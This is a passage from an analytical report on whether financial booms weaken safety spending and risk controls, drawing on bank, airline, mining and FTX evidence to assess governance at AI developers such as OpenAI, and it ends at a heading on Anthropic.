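One explanation is that lenders trust profitable firms. *Bank profitability, leverage constraints, and risk-taking* (Martynova, Ratnovski and Vlahu, 2019) presents a model in which higher profits let a bank borrow more and take risks on a larger scale. Suppose the firm whose future is worth 1,000 can borrow enough to make the earlier gamble ten times as large. It now stands to gain 100, while a 5 per cent chance of ruin still means an expected loss of 50, so it is as willing to gamble as the firm worth 100. UBS fits this account, because its high credit rating let it borrow cheaply to invest in mortgage securities.

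Another explanation is that share prices are a poor measure of franchise value (also called charter value) during a boom. In *Charter value, Tobin's Q and bank risk*, Jones, Miller and Yeager (2011) pointed out that Tobin's Q, the usual market measure, rose sharply in the 1990s even though deregulation was still increasing competition. They concluded that true charter values had been falling and that this contributed to the risk-taking before 2008. Tobin's Q could still be used to rank banks against one another, but its general rise was misleading. An AI developer valued at a trillion dollars may therefore have less to protect than its share price suggests.

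### A retracted finding about hedging

A poor firm might also neglect protection because it can't spare the money. For example, hedging (arranging in advance for a gain that will offset a possible loss) often ties up assets pledged as collateral, which the firm may prefer to use to borrow for its main business.

Rampini, Viswanathan and Vuillemey (2019), in *Risk Management in Financial Institutions*, reported that institutions with more net worth (assets minus debts) hedged more, and that they reduced their hedging when falling house prices lowered their net worth. This would have been unusually direct evidence that having more money makes institutions more cautious, because their exposure to house prices offered a way to separate cause from correlation.

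The authors have retracted the paper. Guest (2021), in a replication also called *Risk Management in Financial Institutions*, found that the correlation between net worth and hedging depended on an institution's size. The fall in house prices had mixed effects on hedging. If the explanation were right, those effects should have been stronger at institutions with more exposure to real estate, but they were not. According to Retraction Watch's *Researchers forfeit $10,000 award when paper’s findings can’t be replicated* (2021), the code the authors supplied did not reproduce some of the central results, and the co-author who handled the data said the original files were lost. The authors returned the prize they had won for the paper.

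Poor firms may still hedge less, but these results aren't evidence for it. Guest didn't show that richer firms hedge less either.

### Airlines, workplaces and mines

Physical accidents are closer to this report's subject than hedging is, and harder to hide than financial risk. *Profitability and Product Quality* (Rose, 1990) studied 35 large American passenger airlines between 1957 and 1986. Because an accident is expensive and could itself lower profits, the study related each airline's accidents in one year to its operating margin (profit before interest and tax as a share of revenue) in the year before. The analysis also allowed for the number and length of flights, the airline's accumulated experience, the share of international flights and general changes over time.

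Rose counted all accidents that caused serious injury or substantial damage, because the average airline had about 1.35 accidents a year but a fatal one only about every six years. Lower profits were associated with more accidents the following year, particularly at smaller airlines. This would fit with struggling airlines putting off maintenance or spending less on training, although Rose could not observe those decisions directly. Airlines had to meet federal safety standards, whereas AI developers have fewer binding rules to stop them from cutting back on safety, so a shortage of money might affect them more.

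Rose also examined less serious incidents but trusted those figures less, because a careful airline may report more of its own mistakes. Counts of incidents at AI developers have the same weakness.

A later study of 133 American airlines between 1990 and 2007, led by Madsen, found a different pattern. Airlines were safest when their results were either much better or much worse than in the recent past, according to BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines profitability and their accident rates*. Each 10 per cent deviation from an airline's profit goal was associated with a 7 per cent lower likelihood of an accident. At that rate, an airline that missed its goal by 30 per cent would be about 20 per cent less likely to have an accident than one that met it exactly.

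In Madsen's study, the likelihood of an airline accident did not keep falling as profits rose. This suggests that the danger comes partly from being close to a target, when a small saving on safety can decide whether managers meet it. Madsen did not think people made this trade consciously. An AI developer close to a revenue target in its funding contracts may therefore be under more pressure to save on safety than one that has comfortably passed it.

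Other evidence suggests that a shortage of money harms safety. In *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (2016), Jonathan Cohn and Malcolm Wardlaw compared injury rates at American workplaces with the finances of the companies that owned them. Injury rates rose with a company's debt and after its cash flow fell, and declined after it received extra cash. Companies with more injuries also lost substantial market value, so saving money on safety often cost shareholders more than it saved.

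In *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety* (2022), Kerwin Charles and colleagues used changes in world metal prices to study how booms affect safety at American mines. These price changes are a good natural test because a single mine has little influence on them. When prices rose, injury rates went up and mines broke more safety rules. But when a shock increased only a mine's cash flow, injuries fell.

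The two results are compatible because a price rise gives a mine more money but also makes each hour of production more valuable. Suppose an hour of safety work costs a mine 100 in wages and 400 in lost ore, and prevents injuries that would have cost it 600, so the work is worth doing. If the price of ore doubles, the lost ore is worth 800 and the hour costs 900, so the mine skips it despite being richer. A gift of cash would have left the cost at 500, and might have helped a mine that could not otherwise pay the wages.

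A speculative boom brings AI developers both kinds of change. The $79 billion that Anthropic raised in its listing is mostly like the gift of cash, while revenue that grows by 45 per cent in a quarter is like the rise in the price of ore. Computing power is the resource most clearly like the miner's hour, because a developer with more customers than its chips can serve gives up revenue whenever it uses those chips for safety tests. Extra money doesn't remove that cost until the developer can get more chips.

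In the mines, the higher reward for output had the stronger effect. This matches Bouvard and Lee's model, in which firms skip useful checks when profits are high. The comparison with mines probably overstates the danger for AI developers because, unlike a mine, they can keep selling while they carry out checks.

### Customers who pay for safety

Safety could also become part of what customers buy. Under the assumptions of *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, businesses pay more for a safer AI model because its mistakes cost them money. For example, a travel agency whose chatbot gives customers bad legal advice may lose its reputation. The agency's cost per unit of output is

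*c* = *a* + *b*/(*k* + *n*^ρ)^β.

Here *a* is the cost with a perfectly trained model, and the fraction is the extra cost of accidents. The AI provider trains its model on *n* safety examples, and the business adds *k* of its own. The exponent ρ is below 1 because the provider's examples are less relevant to any one business. The exponent β measures how quickly training reduces accidents. If β is 0.5, quadrupling the effective training halves the cost of accidents.

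A boom in demand for AI should improve safety in one respect. Each business bargains with the provider over how to divide the savings from a safer model. A larger market raises the return on safety for everyone, and it gives the provider a stronger reason to invest because one improvement serves every customer.

But the provider gets only part of the benefit. Suppose an improvement costs the provider 20 and saves ten customers 3 each, or 30 in total. The industry would gain from it, but if bargaining gives the provider half of the savings, the provider receives only 15 and does not make the improvement. The customers would be willing to contribute more together, but each negotiates its fee alone.

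In the model, the provider invests more in safety if it charges a fixed subscription than if it charges per use, because per-use fees discourage customers from using its AI. Under per-use pricing, closer competition among customers also reduces the provider's investment. Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from per-use fees, so the per-use case, which is less favorable to safety, is the more realistic one.

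The analysis deliberately covers everyday errors and leaves out catastrophic risks. It also assumes a single provider and no large disruption of the customers' industries. Both assumptions fit frontier AI poorly. The main measure of welfare also doesn't count harm to the public.

Even so, the mechanism is plausible for faults that customers can see. A business will soon notice a model that invents facts or deletes files, and may switch to a competitor. It has much less reason to pay extra for a model that is less likely to help a stranger make a biological weapon, since it would bear almost none of that harm. It also could not tell from ordinary use which of two models was less likely to give such help. Customer demand may therefore lead a developer to spend heavily on reliability and little on preventing unlikely but catastrophic harms, while describing all of this spending as safety.

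### What developers spend

Frontier developers do not routinely report what share of their money, staff or computing power goes to safety. The most concrete public figure is still the 20 per cent of computing power that OpenAI promised its Superalignment team in 2023, which does not show how much the team received.

In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024), Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues estimated that only 1 to 3 per cent of AI publications were about safety. They called on large companies and public funders to devote at least a third of their AI research budgets to safety and ethics. Publications are a poor measure of companies' safety work, however, because much testing and security work never appears in a journal.

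Any figure a developer gave for safety spending would also depend on what it counted. Training a model to follow instructions makes it safer, but also easier to sell. Security staff protect customers' data as well as the model. A company that wanted to look careful could count all of this, while another doing the same work but counting only research on catastrophic risks might report a tenth as much.

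One per cent of Anthropic's yearly revenue, at its third-quarter pace, would pay for more than 1,300 people to work on safety at $500,000 each. Few universities or government bodies could match that. This is a strong argument in favor of rich developers, as long as they choose to spend the money on it.

Growth in a developer's safety budget helps research and pre-release testing even if safety's share of total spending falls, but it may not be enough for daily monitoring. Suppose total spending grows from 1,000 to 4,000 and safety spending from 100 to 200. Safety's share has halved, but the developer can run twice as many tests on a new model. If the number of agents, training tasks and security alerts has quadrupled, though, the people who check them have fallen behind.

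Whether a developer acts carefully seems to depend on more than money. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, the month it set out to raise $30 billion. If a developer could be careful only when it had money to spare, OpenAI would probably have released the model.

### Losses the owners do not bear

Franchise value works by making owners fear a loss, but limited liability caps that loss at the amount they have invested, however much damage the company does.

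Suppose a shortcut would add $3 billion to the profits of a company worth $1.5 trillion, Anthropic's value at its listing. The shortcut also has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe that would do $10 trillion of damage and destroy the company. The expected damage is $10 billion, more than three times the gain. The owners' expected loss is only $1.5 billion, so on average they gain by taking the shortcut.

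High valuations give a company's owners more reason to prevent accidents, up to a point. If the company were worth $100 billion, its owners would expect to lose only $0.1 billion from the same risk. A boom that multiplies the company's value by 15 raises that expected loss to $1.5 billion, which could be enough to make them prevent many smaller accidents. It is not enough for a catastrophe that would cost more than the company is worth. Some proposals would require developers to carry insurance against such harm, so that they pay for the risk in advance.

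The owners could also die in a catastrophe or lose their other investments, and limited liability doesn't remove that reason to be careful. But each owner would suffer only a tiny part of the total harm, while receiving a full share of the profit from taking the risk.

Reckless rivals can also reduce a developer's franchise value, which makes caution less worthwhile. In the model by Hellmann and colleagues, a prudent bank keeps its franchise, but a careful AI developer could lose its business because of a rival's accident, either directly or because governments shut down the whole industry. Suppose a developer expects to earn 50 a year and discounts future profits at 5 per cent, so those profits are worth about 1,000 today. If its rivals create a 20 per cent chance each year of ending the business for everyone, its future profits are worth only about 200, which is where the original gamble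 breaks even.

A valuable future can even be a reason to hurry. If waiting for more tests carries an 8 per cent chance of permanently losing the market to a rival, and rushing carries a 5 per cent chance of ruin, a firm whose future is worth 1,000 loses 80 on average by waiting and 50 by rushing. The difference grows as the future becomes more valuable. Franchise value therefore encourages caution only if an accident threatens the firm's future more than a delay does. A short delay is probably a small threat to a developer with loyal customers and several good models, but it would be a large one if AI development turned out to be a race with a single winner.

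### If the money runs out

A crash would reduce franchise value and cash at the same time. American savings and loan associations, or thrifts, show how dangerous that can be. According to Demsetz and colleagues, thrifts had already lost much of their franchise value to competition when rising interest rates around 1980 reduced the value of their mortgages and wiped out much of their capital. Their owners had little reason to rebuild it, and many instead used insured deposits to buy junk bonds and commercial real estate. A wave of failures followed. Hellmann and colleagues put the losses at about $180 billion, or 3.2 per cent of American national income.

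Economists call this gambling on resurrection. If the firm in the first example has a future worth only 20, a gamble that adds 10 is worth taking if the risk of ruin is below 50 per cent. A failing AI developer might release a doubtful model for the same reason, hoping to persuade investors to fund it for one more round. Closing its risk function to save money would be another way to stay in business a little longer.

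Managers could cut safety budgets without being desperate. Research on the dangers of future models brings in no revenue this year, so it is an obvious place to save money. Work that customers notice, such as preventing leaks of their data, would probably survive longer. Evidence from airlines and workplaces suggests that safety would suffer, at least at the weaker companies.

The damage would be uneven. OpenAI, which depends on new money from investors, would be in trouble sooner than Anthropic, which has a large reserve. Google DeepMind's parent company profits from other businesses, so DeepMind's safety budget would depend more on its parent's priorities than on investors' willingness to fund AI.

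A crash would also relieve some of the pressure on developers, because with fewer rivals launching models, each could take longer over its tests, as firms do during a bust in Bouvard and Lee's model. Safety researchers could use chips that had no paying customers cheaply. The miners were safer when metal prices were low, and the airlines in Madsen's study were safer when their profits were far below target. A fall in demand might therefore improve safety if developers still had enough cash, but a sudden loss of funding at a developer with large fixed payments would be much more dangerous.

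If an AI developer failed, its models would still exist. Customers might keep using them, and thieves might keep trying to steal them, after the staff who monitored and protected them had left. When an American bank fails, the deposit insurer usually looks for another bank to take over its assets and debts. AI developers have no equivalent arrangement, and creditors would want to sell the models to the highest bidder.

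## Which controls held in banks and crypto firms

Large banks had the same access to cheap credit and many of the same competitors before the 2007 crisis, but some lost far less than others. Comparing them gives a rough idea of which controls keep working in a boom. FTX allows a closer comparison, because two companies it owned kept their customers' assets safe while the rest of the group failed.

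### Eleven firms in 2007

The Senior Supervisors Group's *Observations on Risk Management Practices during the Recent Market Turbulence* (2008) covers eleven of the world's largest banks and securities firms. Supervisors from five countries sent the firms a long questionnaire and met their senior managers in November 2007. They did not name the firms but described four practices that separated those that did well from those that did badly.

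The firms that did well shared information sooner. Nearly all eleven firms were discussing the dangers in the mortgage market by the first half of 2007, but at some, managers had raised their concerns with senior executives as early as the summer of 2006. That gave those firms up to a year to sell or hedge while it was still cheap to do so. Firms often already had the information they needed. Some noticed rising defaults in their consumer lending and responded by limiting what their mortgage securities desks could hold. At others, one unit saw that lending standards were slipping while another kept buying the loans.

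The better firms also valued their holdings themselves. They distrusted the rating agencies and had hired people who could judge the underlying mortgages. When trading dried up, they were more likely to sell a small part of a holding to find out its market price. The weaker firms went on valuing the top slices of mortgage CDOs at or near face value while the mortgages underneath deteriorated. Some of them had sophisticated ways of judging credit elsewhere in the business but hadn't applied them to these CDOs.

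A third practice was to charge each business for the risk it created. Many banks had promised to lend to separate investment companies if those companies could no longer borrow elsewhere. Suppose a desk promises to lend up to $10 billion for a yearly fee of 0.1 per cent, or $10 million. In good years the promise costs nothing, so the whole fee looks like profit. If the bank's treasurer charges the desk 0.25 per cent, or $25 million, for keeping cash in reserve, the desk loses $15 million a year and has no reason to make the promise. Some of the better firms stayed out of such businesses because they thought the possible demand for cash outweighed the return.

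The better firms used several measures of risk and could change the assumptions quickly. The weaker ones seemed to depend more on particular measures with outdated or inflexible assumptions, which their managers did not question. The top CDO slices were too new to have a price history, so some of these firms assumed that the slices would be as steady as corporate bonds with the same rating. The better firms sometimes also looked at the plain size of a position and at daily profits and losses, which are crude measures but don't depend on a rating being right.

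Internal emails that a United States Senate subcommittee published in 2010 document this last practice at Goldman Sachs. In December 2006 the bank's mortgage business lost money for ten trading days in a row. The losses were small, but the chief financial officer, David Viniar, called a meeting about them, and the bank began to cut its exposure. Such discipline can protect a firm without protecting anyone else. Goldman went on selling mortgage investments to customers, and in 2010 it paid $550 million to settle a regulator's claim that it had misled the buyers of one of them.

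The supervisors' findings support the idea that growth pressure weakens controls. Firms with large unexpected losses had typically been under pressure to expand faster than their controls could handle, or to defend a leading market position. At some of these firms, trading desks may have freely exceeded the limits on their holdings.

The findings give less support to independence as a remedy. None of the eleven firms cited a lack of independence in its risk function as a problem. Risk functions at the firms in more trouble had less contact with the revenue side of the business. The Senior Supervisors Group wanted risk staff to have authority as well as independence. At the firms that avoided large losses, they had both, along with regular access to senior business managers. This fits Stulz's worry that risk managers will hear about new risks too late if colleagues treat them as police.

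A serious weakness of all this evidence is that everyone involved already knew who had lost money. A manager whose bank sold early is likely to remember using good judgement even if luck played a part, and a supervisor is likely to believe that account. The Senior Supervisors Group warned in its covering letter, dated 6 March 2008, that it had relied mainly on discussions with the firms and had finished its analysis before the turmoil ended. Ten days later Bear Stearns had to sell itself to JPMorgan to avoid bankruptcy, and the worst of the crisis was still six months away.

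### An index of risk functions

A statistical test can avoid some of this hindsight by measuring controls before the losses occur. Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, did this for 72 listed American bank holding companies, which held 78 per cent of the banking system's assets at the end of 2007. From the banks' public filings, they worked out six facts about each bank in each year from 1994 to 2009:

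- whether it had a chief risk officer or someone with an equivalent job
- whether that person was an executive officer
- whether that person was among the five best-paid executives
- how that person's pay compared with the chief executive's
- whether at least one independent director on the board's risk committee had experience in banking or finance
- whether the committee met more often than the average for all the banks

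They combined the six facts into a risk management index, giving most weight to those that tend to go together. They measured a bank's tail risk as its average share-price fall on the worst 5 per cent of trading days in a year, or about 12 days. The fall averaged 4.7 per cent over the whole period.

Banks with a higher index in 2005 and 2006, meaning a stronger risk function, had lower tail risk in 2007 and 2008. After allowing for size, capital and several other characteristics, tail risk was about 10.6 per cent lower at banks whose index was one standard deviation higher. If a typical bank's shares fell by 8 per cent on its worst days, the shares of a bank with that higher index would have fallen by about 7.1 per cent, a modest difference. Banks with a higher index also had fewer bad loans and higher profits in 2007 and 2008.

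Having a chief risk officer cannot by itself explain this result, because every bank had one by 2008, up from 40 per cent in 1994. When Ellul and Yerramilli examined the components of their index separately, lower tail risk and fewer bad loans in the crisis were mainly associated with the quality of the board committee, and higher profits with the risk officer's relative pay. When they compared each bank with itself over the longer period, neither component was clearly linked to tail risk but the full index was, so the evidence favors the combination over any single part.

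The average index score rose from 0.48 in 1994 to 0.73 in 2009, which counts against the view that booms always erode controls. On paper, risk functions became stronger while banks were taking the risks that later ruined some of them. But the index measures rank, pay and meetings, and a bank can improve all three while its staff object less often.

Banks that scored higher on the index had better share returns in 2007 and 2008 but not in other years. Investors therefore gave banks little reason to strengthen risk management during the boom, because a chief executive who did so could not expect it to improve share returns until the boom ended.

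An earlier version of the study with the same title, Ellul and Yerramilli (2010), had more dramatic results. It covered 74 banks over a shorter period. Its index had five components and left out whether a bank had a risk officer at all, because banks did not report this reliably. Ellul and Yerramilli found that a one-standard-deviation rise in the index was associated with a 0.62-standard-deviation fall in tail risk, though they measured tail risk on the market's worst days instead of the bank's own. They also reported that banks with a high index in 2006 held fewer risky mortgage securities and traded fewer derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on the price of something else.

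The later version, which became a journal article in 2013, does not support those two findings. The link with mortgage securities was no longer statistically significant once the analysis allowed for the unusually large holdings of the biggest banks, and there was no clear link with derivatives trading. Strong risk functions were still associated with lower tail risk, but the results no longer supported the most natural explanation, that these banks' risk officers had kept them out of mortgage securities.

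### Risk officers required by law

After the crisis, American lawmakers tried to make every large bank adopt these controls. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 and the rules that followed required listed bank holding companies with at least $10 billion of assets to have a risk committee on the board. Those with at least $50 billion also needed a chief risk officer. They had until 2015 to comply.

This created something like an experiment, because some banks already had these controls and others added them only when the law required it. *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2019), published by the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, compared the two groups before and after the act. Its main measure of risk was how much a bank's share price varied from day to day. Risk fell in both groups after the act, but it fell no further at the 14 banks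 that had to add a committee than at the 38 that already had one.

They also compared banks on either side of the $10 billion line, using those with $3 billion to $17 billion of assets. Banks slightly above and slightly below the line are much alike, except that the law applies only to those above it, so a sudden difference in risk at the line would probably be due to the committee. They found no such difference.

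The results for risk officers are much weaker. The law forced only four banks in the sample to appoint one. Compared with the 19 banks that already had a risk officer, risk at those four ended up higher by 23 per cent of the typical bank's level. But risk had risen more during the crisis at the banks that already had these controls, so it had further to fall afterwards. When Balasubramanyan and colleagues left out 2008 and 2009, the difference was no longer significant. They could not compare banks on either side of the $50 billion line because only three suitable banks were close enough to it. They state in their summary that neither the committee nor the officer affected risk near the thresholds, but they ran the threshold test only for committees.

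The study also measured very little about the officers. It counted a bank as having a chief risk officer if an executive's title included the word "risk". Public documents did not show whether that person had the right experience or reported to the board, although the law required both. The study is therefore a fair test of whether a committee or a title makes a bank safer, and committees do not appear to.

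JPMorgan had both a risk committee and a chief risk officer when its London office lost $6 billion on a flawed trading strategy in 2012, according to Bank Director's *Do Risk Committees and Chief Risk Officers Make Banks Safer?* (2012). A bank can therefore have both and still miss a very large position. One large loss does not prove that the controls were useless, since they may have prevented others.

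### When risk officers favor risk

Some researchers think appointing a risk officer can increase a bank's risk-taking. *The Hazards of Expert Control* (Pernell, Jung and Dobbin, 2017) examines why American banks bought so many new and untested derivatives after appointing risk officers to control their risk-taking. The study covered 157 large banks between 1995 and 2010, according to a University of Toronto account of the research.

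They proposed two explanations. The first is that many risk officers saw their job as earning as much as possible for each unit of risk, and derivatives seemed the right tool for this. On this view, a bank that stayed well inside its permitted limits was wasting capacity. Pernell summarized the attitude in an American Sociological Association release: "The thinking was that this margin for error didn't serve shareholders." This is close to what Minsky feared, except that the people shrinking the margin of safety were the ones the bank had hired to protect it.

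The second explanation is that once a bank has a senior risk officer, the managers of its trading desks may feel that somebody else is handling risk and watch their own behavior less closely. A trader who would once have hesitated over a strange contract now sends it to the risk department, which sees hundreds of them.

Both explanations are plausible, but greater use of derivatives is not in itself a sign of recklessness, because banks also use them to reduce risk. A bank that plans to expand in derivatives also has good reason to hire a risk officer first, so the hire may not have caused the expansion. Consistent with this, Ellul and Yerramilli found that banks with larger derivatives trading businesses scored higher on the index. The useful warning from Pernell, Jung and Dobbin is that a high-ranking risk officer can use that rank to promote risk as well as to limit it.

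### Strong controls or cautious banks

The simplest way to reconcile these studies is that a risk officer's effect depends on power rather than title. Balasubramanyan and colleagues cite earlier research by Vincent Aebi and others, which found that banks whose risk officer reported to the board had better share returns in the crisis, while having a risk committee made no difference. This explanation also fits the study of mortgage lenders by Keys and colleagues, which linked a better-paid head of risk to fewer defaults.

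But Stulz objects that cautious banks choose strong risk functions, which could produce the same pattern even if the functions had no effect. Suppose half of all banks are cautious and lose 5 per cent on bad days, while the other half are aggressive and lose 9 per cent. If four-fifths of the cautious banks and one-fifth of the aggressive ones have a strong risk function, banks with one would lose 5.8 per cent on average and the others 8.2 per cent. A researcher would see an apparent benefit, but a law that forced aggressive banks to build strong risk functions would not reduce their losses.

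Some evidence supports this account. Banks with heavy tail losses in the Russian financial crisis of 1998 scored lower on the index afterwards than other banks, and they did not strengthen their risk functions any more than other banks did. If banks chose their controls by learning from losses, these banks should have been the most eager to improve. It seems more likely that a bank's attitude to risk is a lasting trait that shapes both its investments and its controls.

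Ellul and Yerramilli tried to deal with this problem in two ways. First, they compared each bank only with itself in other years, which removes the effect of any lasting trait. A rise of one standard deviation in the index went with a 13 per cent fall in tail risk. Second, they predicted each bank's index from how much other banks of similar size had strengthened theirs between 1998 and 2000, since changes at other banks should not reflect this bank's own taste for risk. The link with lower tail risk remained, but banks of similar size tend to be in similar businesses and face similar supervision, so this second test isn't decisive. Ellul and Yerramilli believe that both explanations are partly true and hard to separate.

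The banks in the Cleveland study that had to add a risk committee did so between 2010 and 2015, when the United States had no banking crisis and regulators were testing whether large banks could survive one. Such a period offers little evidence of whether a control against rare losses works. If a risk committee cuts the chance of a disaster from 2 per cent a year to 1 per cent, 14 banks observed for four years would suffer about 1.1 disasters without it and 0.6 with it, a difference too small to detect. Share prices might reflect the lower danger, but only if investors noticed it, and they had ignored risk functions in earlier quiet years.

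A strong risk function probably helps a bank whose leaders want it to work, but there is no good evidence that it restrains leaders who don't. This is discouraging because a boom may change what the leaders want.

### Personal liability

Another approach leaves the risk function alone and changes what leaders stand to lose. Under double liability in the nineteenth century, shareholders of a failed American national bank could lose their shares and also owe up to the shares' face value. The people who ran banks usually owned shares in them, so they could lose personal wealth if the bank failed.

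In *For Richer, for Poorer* (2021), Peter Koudijs, Laura Salisbury and Gurpal Sran used changes in marriage law to measure how bankers' personal exposure to losses affected banks in New England between 1867 and 1880. Under the old rules, much of what a wife owned passed to her husband, and his creditors could take it. New laws protected a wife's property, but only for couples who married after the change. Two bankers with similar banks and equally rich wives could therefore have very different amounts at stake.

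The bankers with less to lose took more risk. Their banks borrowed more relative to the owners' capital, and were more likely to break lending rules and to renew bad loans to hide that borrowers could not pay. These banks also lost more capital and deposits in the long depression that began in 1873. This is better evidence of cause than most of the research on risk officers, because few bankers would have chosen a wedding date based on their bank's finances. But bankers who married later were usually younger, so the comparison depends on separating the effect of the law from the effect of age.

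Bankers have more reason to avoid risky gambles when they are personally liable for the bank's debts. Suppose a banker has $1 million in the bank's shares and $3 million in other property, and a gamble would add $100,000 to the banker's income but has a 5 per cent chance of ruining the bank. If only the shares are at risk, the expected loss is $50,000, so the gamble is attractive. If creditors can take the other property as well, the expected loss rises to $200,000, which is more than the banker would gain.

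Benjamin Esty also found in 1998 that early American banks under stricter liability rules held fewer risky assets, and were less likely to buy more of them when their own net worth fell. The second result matters because weak firms are the most tempted to take risks in the hope of recovering. Richard Grossman compared states with different rules and found that double liability reduced risk in normal times, but not during widespread financial distress. The United States largely abandoned double liability in the 1930s, after it had not prevented bank failures in which many shareholders lost their savings.

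Fahlenbrach and Stulz found, by contrast, that bank managers with larger shareholdings did worse in the crisis of 2008. The difference likely has two causes. Modern managers can lose the value of their shares but not their houses or savings, while the New England bankers could lose more than they had invested. The New England bankers also made ordinary loans to people they could question, and they knew when they were breaking a rule. Liability would have had less effect at UBS, where the staff who bought the mortgage securities believed the securities were safe.

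Modern rules are milder. Since 2016, British regulators have required banks to name the senior manager responsible for each important area, and they can fine or ban that person for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent a breach. This at least makes it harder for managers to blame a committee. The requirement took effect after the last great boom in bank lending, so it hasn't been tested in a comparable one.

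### FTX Japan and LedgerX

When FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, most customers of its main exchange could not withdraw their coins or cash. Two of its subsidiaries fared much better. Because they had the same owner as the main exchange and operated in the same boom, comparing them with it avoids many of the differences that make it hard to compare one bank with another.

FTX Japan operated under unusually strict rules, which Japan had adopted after large thefts from two exchanges, Mt. Gox and Coincheck. An exchange had to keep customers' assets separate from its own and hold customers' cash in trust. Outside accountants checked the separation. The exchange also had to keep at least 95 per cent of customers' coins in offline wallets, and for any it kept online, it had to set aside an equal amount of the same coin from its own holdings.

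Japan's Financial Services Agency also acted quickly. On 10 November 2022, the day before the FTX group filed for bankruptcy, it ordered FTX Japan to suspend its business and keep its assets in the country. This prevented the parent company from taking the money before the filing. FTX Japan began letting customers withdraw their assets in February 2023, about three months later.

In 2021 FTX bought LedgerX, an American exchange and clearing house for crypto derivatives. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates American derivatives markets, required LedgerX to keep customers' property separate and to report on that property regularly. LedgerX stayed solvent and out of FTX's bankruptcy, and the FTX estate sold it in 2023 for about $50 million. The commission's chairman, Rostin Behnam, told senators in December 2022 that LedgerX customers' property was safe, and credited regulation.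 He was then asking Congress for more power over crypto, but the outcome supports his claim.

Customers of FTX Japan fared much better than customers of the main exchange, even though the FTX estate eventually recovered a great deal of money. The bankruptcy court valued each customer's coins at their price in November 2022, when a bitcoin was worth about $16,900. A customer of the main exchange with a small claim for one bitcoin received about $20,000 in February 2025, when a bitcoin cost about $95,000. A customer of FTX Japan could have withdrawn the bitcoin itself two years earlier.

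A licence alone did not protect customers. FTX's Australian company also had one, which it got by buying a licensed firm. But the licence covered derivatives, and Australia had no equivalent of the Japanese rules on keeping customers' coins. Roughly 30,000 Australian customers became creditors when the company collapsed.

The two successes are limited evidence that the controls worked. Both subsidiaries were small compared with the roughly $8 billion missing from the main exchange, so FTX's leaders had little to gain by raiding them and risking a regulator's attention. Both had also been regulated businesses before FTX bought them, with their own staff and systems. John Ray, who took over FTX in bankruptcy, said many of its licensed subsidiaries were solvent and responsibly managed, which suggests good managers may deserve some of the credit.

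Still, one difference between these controls and a bank's risk function probably matters. A risk officer has to win an argument with people who expect to make money, and a boom strengthens their case. At FTX Japan and LedgerX, people outside the group had already made the important decision. To use customers' money, the founder would have had to break the law while a regulator was checking, and promoting a friendlier risk officer or setting a higher growth target would not have changed that.

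Such a rule works best when the assets it protects are easy to count and keep separate. Customers' coins are, but a bank's loans are not, because the bank's business is lending out depositors' money. Banks still need people who understand the risks that depend on judgement and can object.

### How good the evidence is

The table lists the main features in roughly increasing order of how convincing the evidence for them is.

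| Feature | Evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| A chief risk officer in title only | No clear benefit at the four banks that Balasubramanyan and colleagues studied; more new derivatives according to Pernell, Jung and Dobbin | Weak evidence, and none of it favorable |
| A board risk committee required by law | No effect on risk at 14 banks or around the $10 billion threshold | Moderate evidence of no effect in calm years; no test in a crisis |
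| Early sharing of information, independent valuation and several measures of risk | The Senior Supervisors Group found them at the firms that did well in 2007 | Detailed, but only eleven firms, judged after the losses |
| Charging each business for its risk | The same comparison, the losses at UBS and the model by Landier and colleagues | Moderate; the theory and the cases agree |
| A powerful risk officer with an active, experienced board committee | Lower tail risk at 72 banks, according to Ellul and Yerramilli | Good evidence of a link, weaker evidence of cause |
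| Personal liability for managers and owners | Less risk at New England banks and under double liability | Fairly strong for risks that managers can see; old and from small banks |
| Legally separate customer assets, checked by an outside regulator | FTX Japan and LedgerX protected customers while their parent failed | Very clear in these two cases; limited to assets that a firm can keep apart |

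## Governance structures at AI developers

A regulator can require a crypto exchange to secure and count its customers' coins, but someone has to judge that an AI model is dangerous before it can be held back. Safety discipline at an AI developer therefore depends heavily on who can stop a release, who can remove that person, whether that person profits from the launch, and whether anyone has ever used the power to stop one.

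### OpenAI's nonprofit

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. When it set up a business in 2019 to raise money, the nonprofit's board kept control, and the independent directors held no shares in the business. On 17 November 2023 four of the six directors dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. More than 700 of about 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had voted against him left the board.

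OpenAI's directors had full legal authority to dismiss Altman but little other leverage. Employees had been about to sell some of their shares at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion, and the dismissal put the sale at risk. Nearly everyone the directors governed stood to gain from the company's growth, while the directors' own pay, in effect, did not depend on it. The episode is weaker evidence about safety than it first appears, because the law firm that reviewed it for OpenAI concluded that the directors acted because they had lost trust in Altman, not because of concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Still, a board that has to reverse a dismissal would probably also struggle to stop a launch that the staff wanted.

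In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. OpenAI's nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 per cent of the shares and kept the right to appoint and remove the company's directors. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities in their states, agreed not to oppose the change if OpenAI accepted certain conditions. On questions of safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns. The Foundation's safety committee can require precautions, up to halting a release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit the release. OpenAI must also notify the attorneys general before making major changes to its governance.

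On paper, OpenAI's safety committee has the clearest power to stop a release at any frontier developer. *Openai independent safety board stop model releases* reports that Altman once sat on the committee but had left by September 2024. It compares the committee with Meta's Oversight Board, which rules on what users may post and has no members from Meta's own board. OpenAI's committee is less separate from the company. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, is not a director of the company, but most of the Foundation's directors were also company directors when the new structure began.

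The Foundation also has a great deal of money at stake. Later funding rounds have probably reduced its share, but even a fifth of OpenAI would be worth $250 billion at the valuation the company was seeking in late 2026. If a delayed launch lowered that valuation by 1 per cent, the Foundation would lose $2.5 billion. The directors would not lose this money personally, but because it is for charity, they could easily persuade themselves that a launch serves the mission. There is no public record of the committee halting a release.

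### Anthropic's trust

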